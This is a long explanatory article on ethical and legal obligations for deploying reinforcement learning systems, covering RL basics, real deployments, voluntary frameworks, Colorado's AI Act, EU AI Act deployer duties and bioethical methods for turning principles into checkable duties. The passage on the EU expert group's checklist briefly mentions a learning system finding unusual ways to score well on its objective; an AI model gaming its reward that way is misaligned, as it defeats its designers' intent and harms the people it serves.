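# Ethical guidelines for deploying reinforcement learning systems that affect people or the environment

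## How reinforcement learning works and who is involved when it is deployed

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system improves its choice of actions by trying them and receiving rewards. Companies and public bodies use it to pick videos for viewers, match drivers with passengers, time health reminders, order stock and cool buildings. Ethical guidelines for deploying RL concern what the people who build and run these systems owe to everyone affected and to the environment. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that such guidelines have to start early because the main risks of RL begin when a designer specifies the task, whereas those of most machine learning lie in a model's outputs.

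### The learning loop

The software that makes the choices is called the *agent*. It acts on an *environment*, which may be one person, a crowd of app users or a chiller plant. At each decision time, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the *state*), selects an *action* and gets back a number (the *reward*). The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The *policy* is the learned rule that assigns an action to each situation, and the *reward function* is the score that training pushes as high as possible over time. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) warns against reading much into the word "agent", which means only that the human designer is one step removed from each choice, not that the software is aware or responsible.

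Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the loop with an imaginary video app. The state is what a user has watched and skipped, the action is the next video, and the reward is the time the user spends watching. A designer could write the policy by hand, such as "show recent videos on the topic this user finishes most often", but that rule gets boring and never introduces other topics the user might like. With RL, the designer chooses only the reward and the general form of the policy, and an algorithm adjusts the rest by trial and error. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, would only predict how long the user will watch a given video, whereas RL chooses the video and takes later viewing into account.

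That forward view has an exact form. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define the value of a policy π, starting from a state s, as a weighted sum of rewards. Written out term by term, it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \dots\right]$$

Here R_1 is the reward at the first step, R_2 the reward at the second and so on, and E is the average over everything that might happen when π chooses the actions. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after. The sum is the *discounted return*, and the best policy is the one that makes its average largest.

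A reinforcement learning system with discount factor γ plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or ten steps when γ is 0.9. Designers choose very different values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system for bidding on Meta's advertising platform that used 0.9998 with one-minute steps, or about three and a half days. A system for ranking new products on the shopping site Taobao used 0.5 with daily steps, or about two days. The choice is partly an ethical one, especially where harms arrive late, as environmental harms often do.

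### A worked example

Suppose a health app sends one of two messages, A or B, each afternoon to encourage a walk. The reward is 1 if the person goes for a walk within the hour and 0 otherwise. After the app has sent each message 20 times, A has led to 8 walks and B to 6, so their average rewards are 0.40 and 0.30. If the app always sends the message with the higher average, it will now send only A for as long as A's average stays above 0.30, and nobody will find out whether B just had an unlucky start.

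So the designer makes the app send the apparently worse message 10% of the time. This is called *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does, even though another action currently looks better. Rules that mix random choices with the current favourite are called ε-greedy. Suppose B is actually the better message and leads to a walk half the time, against 40% for A. Of the next 200 messages, about 180 will be A and 20 will be B, and B's record will reach roughly 16 walks out of 40, level with A. Soon after that, B becomes the favourite, and the app averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49 walks per message, instead of the 0.40 it would have averaged without exploration.

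But B might have been the worse message, with a true rate of 0.30. The app would still have sent it 10% of the time, for an average rate of 0.39. That is one fewer walk per hundred messages, and the loss falls on the people who happened to get B. Nobody knows whether B is better or worse when the app chooses which message to send.

The example so far is a *bandit*, the simplest kind of RL problem, in which each choice produces its reward immediately and is assumed not to affect later situations. But B might wear people out, so that one B message brings 0.5 expected walks today and only 0.3 a day from then on, while A brings a steady 0.4. A bandit algorithm compares 0.5 with 0.4 and sends B. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.5 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.2 for B and 4.0 for A, so A is better. With γ = 0.3, the returns are about 0.63 for B and 0.57 for A, so B is better. Which message the system prefers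 therefore depends on the designer's settings, even when the data are the same.

Oralytics, a toothbrushing app for people at risk of dental disease, is a real system of this kind. Its trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024, after a university ethics board had approved the study. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm decided whether to send each patient a prompt. The state included the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and use of the app. The algorithm made a prompt more probable the more likely the data so far suggested it was to improve brushing, instead of exploring at a flat 10%. Since 140 decisions per person are too few to learn from one patient at a time, it pooled everyone's data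 and updated a single shared policy every Sunday. The algorithm was a bandit, but the designers corrected the reward by including an estimate of each prompt's later effects.

### When the learning happens

RL systems differ in whether they are still learning when they meet the public, and much of what their deployers owe turns on this.

Some systems learn from records of past decisions and then stay fixed, which is called *offline learning*. Meta's bidding system is an example. A slightly bad bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so the engineers would not try out half-trained policies in live auctions. As Rawat recounts, they added small random variations to the bids of their existing controller for two weeks, on a fraction of traffic, and trained on the resulting 1.2 billion one-minute steps. They then deployed the old controller with new settings. This approach still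 required some exploration, and the random variations lowered performance by about half a percent while they lasted. Before launching a policy learned from records, engineers can use data gathered under a different policy to estimate how the new one would perform, which is called *off-policy evaluation*.

Other systems learn in a simulator or a training process and then stay fixed. Most language models trained with RL are of this kind. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare answers, trained a second model to score answers as those people would, and used RL to train the language model to give answers that scored highly. The public then used the finished model. Rawat therefore counts this as RL at training time, not as evidence about live control. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, a recent model for writing software, was trained in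 a simulated copy of its maker's coding tool, with rewards for brevity and elegance as well as success.

The third arrangement is *online learning*, which continues while the system is in use. Oralytics worked this way. So does Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor says Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company has since extended the method to Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that new versions come out as often as every five hours, after passing automatic tests. One product can therefore combine simulated training with learning from live users. Periodic retraining falls between a fixed policy and online learning. Alibaba retrains its stock-ordering policy about every six weeks and Facebook retrained its notification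 policy daily, so each policy was fixed between updates but kept changing in response to its own results.

In *Position*, a paper for a major machine learning conference, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that far more RL systems should keep learning after deployment. They observe that most deployed RL follows a "train-then-fix" pattern, although the world changes after launch and the reward signal often remains available. Their evidence includes Cursor Tab, which made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, and the ride-hailing firm Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders learned online from 2021 and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. They chose these successes to support their argument, using the firms' own figures, and the examples don't show how often continual learning goes wrong. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that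 can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive live experiments before the full launch.

### What makes RL ethically distinctive

Someone chooses the reward, the quantity that a reinforcement learning system maximises. For its stock-ordering system, Alibaba set a one-point fall in the percentage of days out of stock to be worth about as much as two days' less time in the warehouse. Such choices are mostly commercial in a warehouse but less so in a news feed or a road network, where Gilbert and colleagues hold that specifying the reward often amounts to making public policy.

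The system's actions also change the people and the data it later learns from. When Lyft's algorithm sends a driver across town, it changes which matches are possible ten minutes later. When a recommender favours certain videos, creators may start making more of them. Gilbert and colleagues concede that ordinary predictive models have similar effects if their owners keep retraining them on fresh data; RL differs by making the feedback part of what the system optimises. The strength of the effect varies with the setting. It is clear for drivers, because each trip changes where they are. The effect on viewers' tastes is less well measured, and Rawat points out that YouTube's published tests of its RL recommender never isolated the effect of recommendations on users' later behaviour.

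An RL system learns partly by trying actions whose results are uncertain, and if it learns online, it tries them on the public. Greece used an RL system called Eva at its borders in the summer of 2020. The country could not test every arriving traveller for COVID-19, so Eva chose whom to test using age group, gender, place of origin and recent test results. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta estimate in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that random testing at the height of the season would have caught only about 54% as many infections as Eva did. Eva also assigned a few tests to types of traveller who looked safe, because only tests would reveal whether a group had become riskier. These tests served mainly to inform decisions about other people.

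### The parties

EU law assigns separate duties to the *provider* and the *deployer* of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer uses it under their own authority in the course of an organised activity. Two other roles matter for ethics. A *user* operates the system or deals with it directly, and an *affected person* is anyone whose interests the system's actions affect, whether or not they use it.

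Eva came before the EU's AI Act, but it shows who fills each role. Three academics at American universities designed the algorithm with the Greek government, which set the testing budgets and ran the borders. The government was the deployer, and could arguably count as the provider too because it had the system developed. Travellers filled in a form for Eva at least a day before arrival. People living in Greece did not use the system, but their risk of infection depended on which passengers it let through untested.

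Lyft fills both legal roles, provider and deployer. Cursor is only the provider when another firm deploys its editor by giving it to programmers. Those programmers are the users, and whoever later relies on their software is affected. Cursor keeps changing the product based on the programmers' reactions long after the deployer has adopted it. Suppliers can also be involved. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that a third party built and maintained the Oralytics app and the toothbrush data service, on which the algorithm depended for everything it learned.

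In some settings, almost none of the people an RL system affects are its users. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to control traffic lights with RL, where each signal is an agent and the reward is tied to measures such as average travel time. Every driver and pedestrian at the junction would be affected, and none would have an account to close or a setting to change.

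### Where RL is in use

The table lists documented cases.

| Area | System | What it decides | How it learns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recommendation | YouTube | Which videos enter the shortlist for ranking | Continuous retraining on logged recommendations | Rawat |
| Notifications | Facebook | Whether to send or drop each one | Daily retraining | Rawat |
| Advertising | Meta | Settings of the rule that places bids | From records, then fixed | Rawat |
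| Ride-hailing | DiDi | How much a driver's future location is worth | Online | Rawat |
| Ride-hailing | Lyft | Which driver gets which request | Online | Behdin and colleagues |
| Retail stock | Alibaba's Tmall | How much to order | Retraining about every six weeks | Rawat |
| Building cooling (trial) | BCOOLER, at two sites | Targets for the cooling equipment | Daily retraining | Rawat |
| Oral health (trial) | Oralytics | Whether to send a prompt | Online, weekly | Trella and colleagues |
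| Programming | Cursor Tab | Which edit to suggest | Online, in cycles of about two hours | Behdin and colleagues |

Several of these accounts date from 2018 to 2022, and the firms may have changed the systems since. Nearly all the confirmed cases in Rawat's survey come from a few very large technology companies. These companies used RL for one narrow decision within a system that already worked, and the typical gain was one or two percent. The cooling trial had larger gains, with energy savings of 9% and 13% at its two sites.

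Sources disagree about which systems belong on a list of RL deployments. Whittlestone and colleagues included the cooling of Google's data centres, but Rawat leaves it out until a public primary source shows that the controller uses RL rather than another predictive method. Rawat also finds no confirmed deployment in healthcare. That seems too strict, since the same survey includes a cooling trial in two buildings. Oralytics treated real patients, and Gazi and colleagues cite several other recent clinical trials. They also describe HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, which its designers have deployed four times with different groups, from sedentary adults to people with high blood pressure or obesity. There is much less evidence of deployment in industry. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies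 that had moved RL from simulation to a working plant.

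## What existing AI ethics frameworks and laws require of deployers

The best-known international texts on AI ethics are voluntary. The main binding law, the European Union's AI Act, sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, but none applies before December 2027. Until then, deployers of RL systems work mostly under general law, such as data protection, employment and medical law, and under the commitments in their own policies and contracts.

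### Five voluntary frameworks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles cover well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

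A High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

Two other texts are closer to management manuals. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

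| Framework | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | What it expects of those who use AI | Systems that learn in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | No | Governments and "AI actors", including organisations that deploy or operate AI | Manage risk continually; let people challenge outputs that harm them | Its definition of AI includes "adaptiveness after deployment" |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | Member states first, then everyone who builds or uses AI | Assess ethical impact; keep a human responsible | Names RL as a method, with no special rule for it |
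| EU expert group's guidelines | No | Developers, deployers, end-users | Make sure the systems they use meet the seven requirements | Yes, most directly in a 2020 checklist |
| NIST framework | No | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Monitor, hear complaints, be able to switch the system off | Notes that risks may grow as systems adapt |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract or a decision to seek certification | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Assess impacts; keep to the intended use | Yes, as needing special consideration |

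If the company behind the walking app described earlier adopted the NIST framework, it would write down who may switch the algorithm off, track how well the messages work and for whom, give users a way to complain, and plan for retiring the system. Under the OECD's 2024 revision, operators should also be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves badly. None of the five texts specifies whether sending the apparently worse message 10% of the time is acceptable, and critics have long called such principles too vague to check.

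The texts differ more on systems that keep learning during use. ISO/IEC 42001 states that continuously learning systems change their behaviour during use, and its guidance calls for monitoring whether they still meet their design goals. The EU expert group's 2020 checklist is more specific. For systems that use online learning, it includes a question on whether the team has considered the harm that could follow if the system finds unusual ways to score well on its objective. This risk is specific to systems that maximise a reward, and a company can answer the question with evidence, but the checklist is voluntary.

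### Colorado's attempt to make it law

The Colorado AI Act, signed in May 2024, covers AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential" decisions about jobs, schooling, credit, healthcare, housing, insurance, and legal or government services. Deployers of these systems would need a risk management policy. The act gives legal weight to two voluntary texts, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, by using them as benchmarks for whether that policy is reasonable.

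As passed, the act also requires deployers to carry out regular impact assessments, tell people when AI is a substantial factor in such a decision, and explain decisions that go against them. People can then correct their data and appeal. A deployer who discovers discrimination has 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Firms with fewer than 50 full-time staff are exempt from several of these duties, but only if they do not train the system on their own data. A small firm whose RL system keeps learning from its own customers after deployment would probably lose that exemption.

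In August 2025 Colorado postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. The president criticised the act in an order that December, and in April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. The lawsuit or further amendments could still affect the act before it starts, so anyone deploying in Colorado should confirm its current status and wording with the state before relying on this outline.

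### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. Among permitted systems, those classed as high-risk carry the heaviest duties. For systems such as chatbots, users must be told that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face very few duties.

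EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new start dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as managing workers or scoring credit;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are built into, regulated products such as medical devices.

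The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on the amendment on 16 June 2026. The amending regulation cites a Council decision of 29 June and is dated 8 July. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, which appears to be a mistake.

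The legislators' main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament briefing lists one published standard as of October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, with the rest still in development. The delay in standards affects deployers indirectly, because their first duty is to follow the provider's instructions, and providers are writing those instructions without settled standards.

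In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. This seems right about the dates, but it understates one substantive change, a narrower definition of "safety component", which matters for the cooling system discussed below.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not settle whether a reinforcement learning policy that has retrained itself many times still has the same design.

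### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

*Article 26* contains most of a deployer's duties, and the 2026 amendment left them unchanged. The European Commission publishes an official copy of the provision with a short summary.

Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. For an RL system, the instructions might limit which actions it may try or specify when to freeze learning. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would probably not meet this requirement by naming a junior technician who has no power to stop the system. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties.

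Article 26 requires deployers who control the input data to make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a fixed policy, whose input is the description of each new situation. It is harder to apply to online learning, because a record of what a driver or patient did is first an input and later training data, and the system's own earlier choices helped to produce it. Article 26 has no separate rule for the reward signal, although a faulty reward can damage a policy faster than a faulty description of one case.

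**Monitoring and suspension.** Deployers must monitor the system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suspension is hard for a firm whose operations depend on the system. A ride-hailing company, for example, would need an older matching rule ready to use instead.

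Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A system that updates every two hours, as Cursor Tab does, would go through more than 2,000 versions in that time. Someone could use the logs to explain a particular decision only if they recorded which version made it, and Article 26 leaves the content of the logs to the provider's design.

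The EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also inform those people. Under Article 86, anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision has the right to an explanation from the deployer of the part the system played.

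Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with regulators, and bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, but only for some deployers. The current text, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, when they use an Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe:

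- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products.

If a government launched Eva, Greece's border-testing system, under these rules, it would probably have to make the assessment, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk posed by people entering a country. The government would have to name the types of traveller likely to be affected, which would reveal that Eva tested some people mainly to learn about others. But the duty applies to the first use, and the deployer must update the assessment only if it thinks something in it has changed. Eva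 shifted its tests between groups as results came in, without any official deciding to change the system. A deployer that wasn't looking for such shifts might never update the assessment.

One provision of the amendment addresses this kind of feedback. It now allows deployers, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. It does not require anyone to look for bias.

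### How to tell whether a system is high-risk

A deployer can work through five steps.

1. **Is it an AI system?** The Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. They "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" matters, because it brings in both fixed policies and online learners.
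2. **Is the practice banned?** If so, the remaining steps do not matter.
3. **Is it part of a regulated product?** A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale.
4. **Does Annex III list its purpose?** The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive. What counts is the purpose the provider intended, and putting a human in the loop does not change it.
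5. **Does an exemption apply?** Some Annex III systems escape because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, for example. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The draft also contains some of the year's first EU guidance on AI agents. "Agent" here usually means a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, which is narrower than the RL meaning. Where several linked components together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system. This would apply to RL as well, so a delivery company could not avoid the high-risk requirements by having one module score its couriers, another predict demand and a third assign the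 jobs.

For four RL systems, the steps lead to these results:

| | Drug-dosing adviser | Job allocation to drivers | Video feed | Building cooling control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | Yes, as a medical device | Yes, if it uses drivers' behaviour or sets their pay | No | Normally not |
| High-risk duties start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | None | None |
| Instructions, oversight, input data, monitoring, logs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
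| Inform workers | Only staff who are themselves subject to it | If the deployer employs the drivers | No | No |
| Inform affected people (Article 26) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rights impact assessment | No | Only if the deployer is a public body or provides a public service | No | No |
| Support AI literacy of staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The requirement in the last row applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. Since the amendment, deployers must take measures to help staff learn about AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

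#### A drug-dosing adviser

Suppose a hospital uses a system, trained on past records, that recommends a dose of blood thinner for each patient. Under EU law, software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device in a class that requires assessment by an outside body. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the product laws in Annex I. The system is therefore high-risk, even if a doctor approves every dose. The exemption in step 5 doesn't apply because it covers only Annex III systems.

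The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, provide oversight, check the input data it controls, monitor the system and keep logs. But the duty to inform affected people and the rights assessment apply only to Annex III systems, and dosing is not on that list. Article 26 therefore entitles a driver to know that a system is helping to allocate jobs, but gives a patient no equivalent right to know that a system proposed the dose. Medical and data protection law may provide that right, though the difference is hard to justify by the size of the risk.

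#### A system allocating jobs to drivers

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, or that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. In draft examples from the European Commission, a ride-hailing platform that adjusts drivers' pay using their ratings, acceptance rates and completion times is high-risk. So is a retailer's scheduler that gives the best shifts to the workers it ranks highest, and neither system could use the exemption.

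A company that matched drivers to passengers only by distance could argue that it falls outside the list, since a car's position is hardly a personal trait. That argument weakens if the policy learns which drivers tend to decline long trips and starts offering them fewer. In another of the Commission's examples, a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for customers is high-risk because its ranking affects who gets work, which weakens the argument further.

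The draft also gives a counter-example, a food delivery app that tells couriers where demand will be high. The app is not high-risk, partly because couriers can ignore the tips without penalty and the company keeps no record of who followed them. An RL version that learned from each courier's responses would struggle to meet the second condition, because it would need that record to learn.

A company that uses a high-risk dispatch system must meet all the general duties in Article 26 and inform its drivers. The separate duty to inform workers applies only to employers, so a platform that treats drivers as self-employed may contest it. The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, also gives platform workers separate rights to information and human review. A private ride-hailing company would not normally have to carry out the rights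 assessment, but a city running its own on-demand buses would if its system used drivers' behaviour in the same way.

#### A video feed

A video feed is not a product that needs outside safety assessment, and Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list video recommendation. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final Act left them out. Annex III does list systems intended to influence elections, but this entry would not normally cover a feed that affects votes as a side effect of maximising viewing time.

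Articles 26 and 27 therefore do not apply to the video feed, even though it reaches far more people than the other three systems. The Act's ban on manipulation still applies. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU also has to assess and reduce risks to society and submit to audits. Smaller platforms do not have these duties. The European Parliament and Council made the risk assessments the starting point for examining AI in the larger platforms, and put the Commission in charge of supervising it. One part of a feed can also be high-risk when the rest is not. The Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include one that targets job adverts at particular social media users.

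#### A building's cooling control

INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* summarises Annex III as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Office cooling is not on the list, though a controller that cools a large data centre might fall under critical digital infrastructure, but only if it were a safety component.

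Under the new definition, a system that only optimises performance or automates a task is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A cooling system like BCOOLER falls outside the definition if ordinary safety controls can override it, but it could be high-risk if it were the only thing keeping a critical data centre's battery room from overheating.

The amendment also narrowed the product route by moving machinery into Section B of Annex I, where Article 26 does not apply. It told the Commission to add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, drawing on the Act's provisions for providers but leaving out Article 26. A chiller's manufacturer could therefore face strict rules for its safety software while the chiller's operator had none of the deployer duties, unless another product law, such as the one on pressure equipment, also applied.

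For an ordinary office building, the operator's only general duty under the EU AI Act is to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The Act classifies systems by their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so wasting electricity for years would not make a cooling policy high-risk. The OECD, UNESCO and the EU expert group, however, all include the environment in their principles.

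## How a general principle becomes a specific obligation

An operator can agree that AI should respect the environment and still not know what to do about an office cooling system that wastes power. Someone first has to turn the principle into an *obligation*, which is a duty assigned to a named party. An outsider must be able to check whether that party has met it. For decades before anyone wrote principles for AI, medical ethicists argued about how to turn principles into obligations.

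The standard bioethics textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, groups ethical norms under four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, treats these principles as firm obligations that give way only when they conflict with another obligation. The principles are deliberately abstract, so a doctor needs another step to get from "do good" to a decision about a patient. The two classic accounts of that step are specification and balancing.

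### Specification and balancing

The philosopher Henry Richardson set out *specification*, a method of narrowing a principle by adding clauses about who must do what, to whom, when and by what means, in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, lists three conditions that a specification must meet. Whatever satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the original. The new clauses must add substance, so carving out an exception is not enough. They must also be relevant to the original norm.

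Beauchamp's example is a doctor who treats patients and also does research on them. The doctor owes present patients the best care and future patients knowledge. One way to specify these obligations is to bar doctors from using their own patients in their research. Another is to allow it if the doctor tells the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. Both are reasonable, and choosing between them requires an argument beyond the principles themselves. A health app that explores has a similar double role, since it serves today's user while gathering data that may mainly help later ones.

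*Balancing* means weighing the conflicting principles in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress imagine a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but rightly stays at the hospital for a life-or-death emergency. They set conditions to keep such judgments from being arbitrary. For instance, breaking the lesser norm must have a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and there must be no morally better alternative. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, objects that these conditions establish that the conflict is real but do not help anyone decide which norm matters more, so people with different intuitions soon run out of reasons to give each other.

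Specification has a similar problem at an earlier stage. Furlan points out that people can narrow a principle to avoid a conflict only if they have already decided which side should give way. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) adds that a finished rule leaves out the reasoning behind it, so people who apply it later may not see which values were overridden. Beauchamp and Childress use both methods. In a passage from their textbook quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, they assign balancing to particular cases and specification to policies.

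Deployers of reinforcement learning systems have little room to balance ethical principles case by case. Nobody weighs them each time Cursor Tab suggests a code edit, for example. The reward, the permitted actions and the limits on exploration already fix any balance between principles, so the deployer has to specify that balance in advance. The deployer should also record what it gave up in doing so, because nobody could recover that from the trained policy.

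### From "be fair" to a duty someone can check

Suppose the walking app has 1,000 users, of whom 800 work days and 200 work nights. Message A gets 40% of day workers to walk but only 10% of night workers. Message B gets 30% of both. Like Oralytics, the app pools everyone's data. A averages 34% and B averages 30%, so the app learns to send A to everyone. The algorithm has correctly picked the message with the higher average reward, but only 10% of night workers walk, when B would have gotten 30% of them to.

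To turn "be fair" into a duty, the company first has to decide whom it must treat fairly. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes several fairness rules for bandits. One always favours a better option over a worse one, and another guarantees every option a minimum number of turns. These rules protect the options, which makes sense when the options are people, such as applicants for a grant. In the walking app, the options are messages. The company's duty therefore has to be to users, because it could treat every message fairly without helping any night workers.

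Next, the company has to choose what to compare. If fairness means an equal number of messages, the app already passes. If it means equal rates of walking, the app should send B to everyone, which adds 40 walks a day among night workers but loses 80 among day workers. Walking rates also differ for reasons the app doesn't control, such as illness or unsafe streets. A third option is to send each group the message that works best for it. This raises the daily total from 340 walks with A alone to 380, but the app needs data on who works nights. This creates a conflict between fairness and privacy, which the company might settle by asking users to volunteer their working hours.

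All three options assume that more walks are better, but a night worker who is short of sleep may doubt this. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues more generally that specification and balancing both need a theory of what is good for people.

The company also needs a threshold, because small gaps arise by chance. If the app explores 10% of the time, 200 night workers receive about 560 B messages in four weeks, enough to estimate B's success rate to within roughly four percentage points. That makes a monthly check with a five-point limit feasible. For a group of 50, the margin would be nearly eight points, so the company would have to experiment more on those people or wait longer to find out whether it was treating them fairly.

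The duty might now read:

> Every four weeks, the company must compare how often each message leads to a walk among day workers and among night workers who have given their hours. If the message it usually sends to either group does worse than another by more than five percentage points, the company must switch that group to the better message within a week and record the change.

An auditor could check this, but it fails Richardson's first condition. The company could comply by deleting message B. No better message would then exist, so the gap would vanish, but night workers would still walk only 10% of the time. The duty needs another clause that forbids the company to withdraw a message that works better for one group unless it offers an equally good replacement. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* recounts that Richardson found the same kind of fault in a rule of Beauchamp and Childress's.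 They had specified respect for autonomy as following a patient's advance directive, but a patient can change their mind without changing the document.

The auditor still could not tell whether five points was the right limit, or why the company looked at working hours rather than age or disability, so someone has to defend those choices separately.

### Mittelstadt's argument against relying on principles

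By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the lists resembled the four principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against taking comfort from this resemblance. He argued that principles influence doctors because of medicine's institutions, and that AI development differs from medicine in four ways that make the same success unlikely.

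Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have *fiduciary* duties, meaning they must put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and ethical decisions become a contest between interests.

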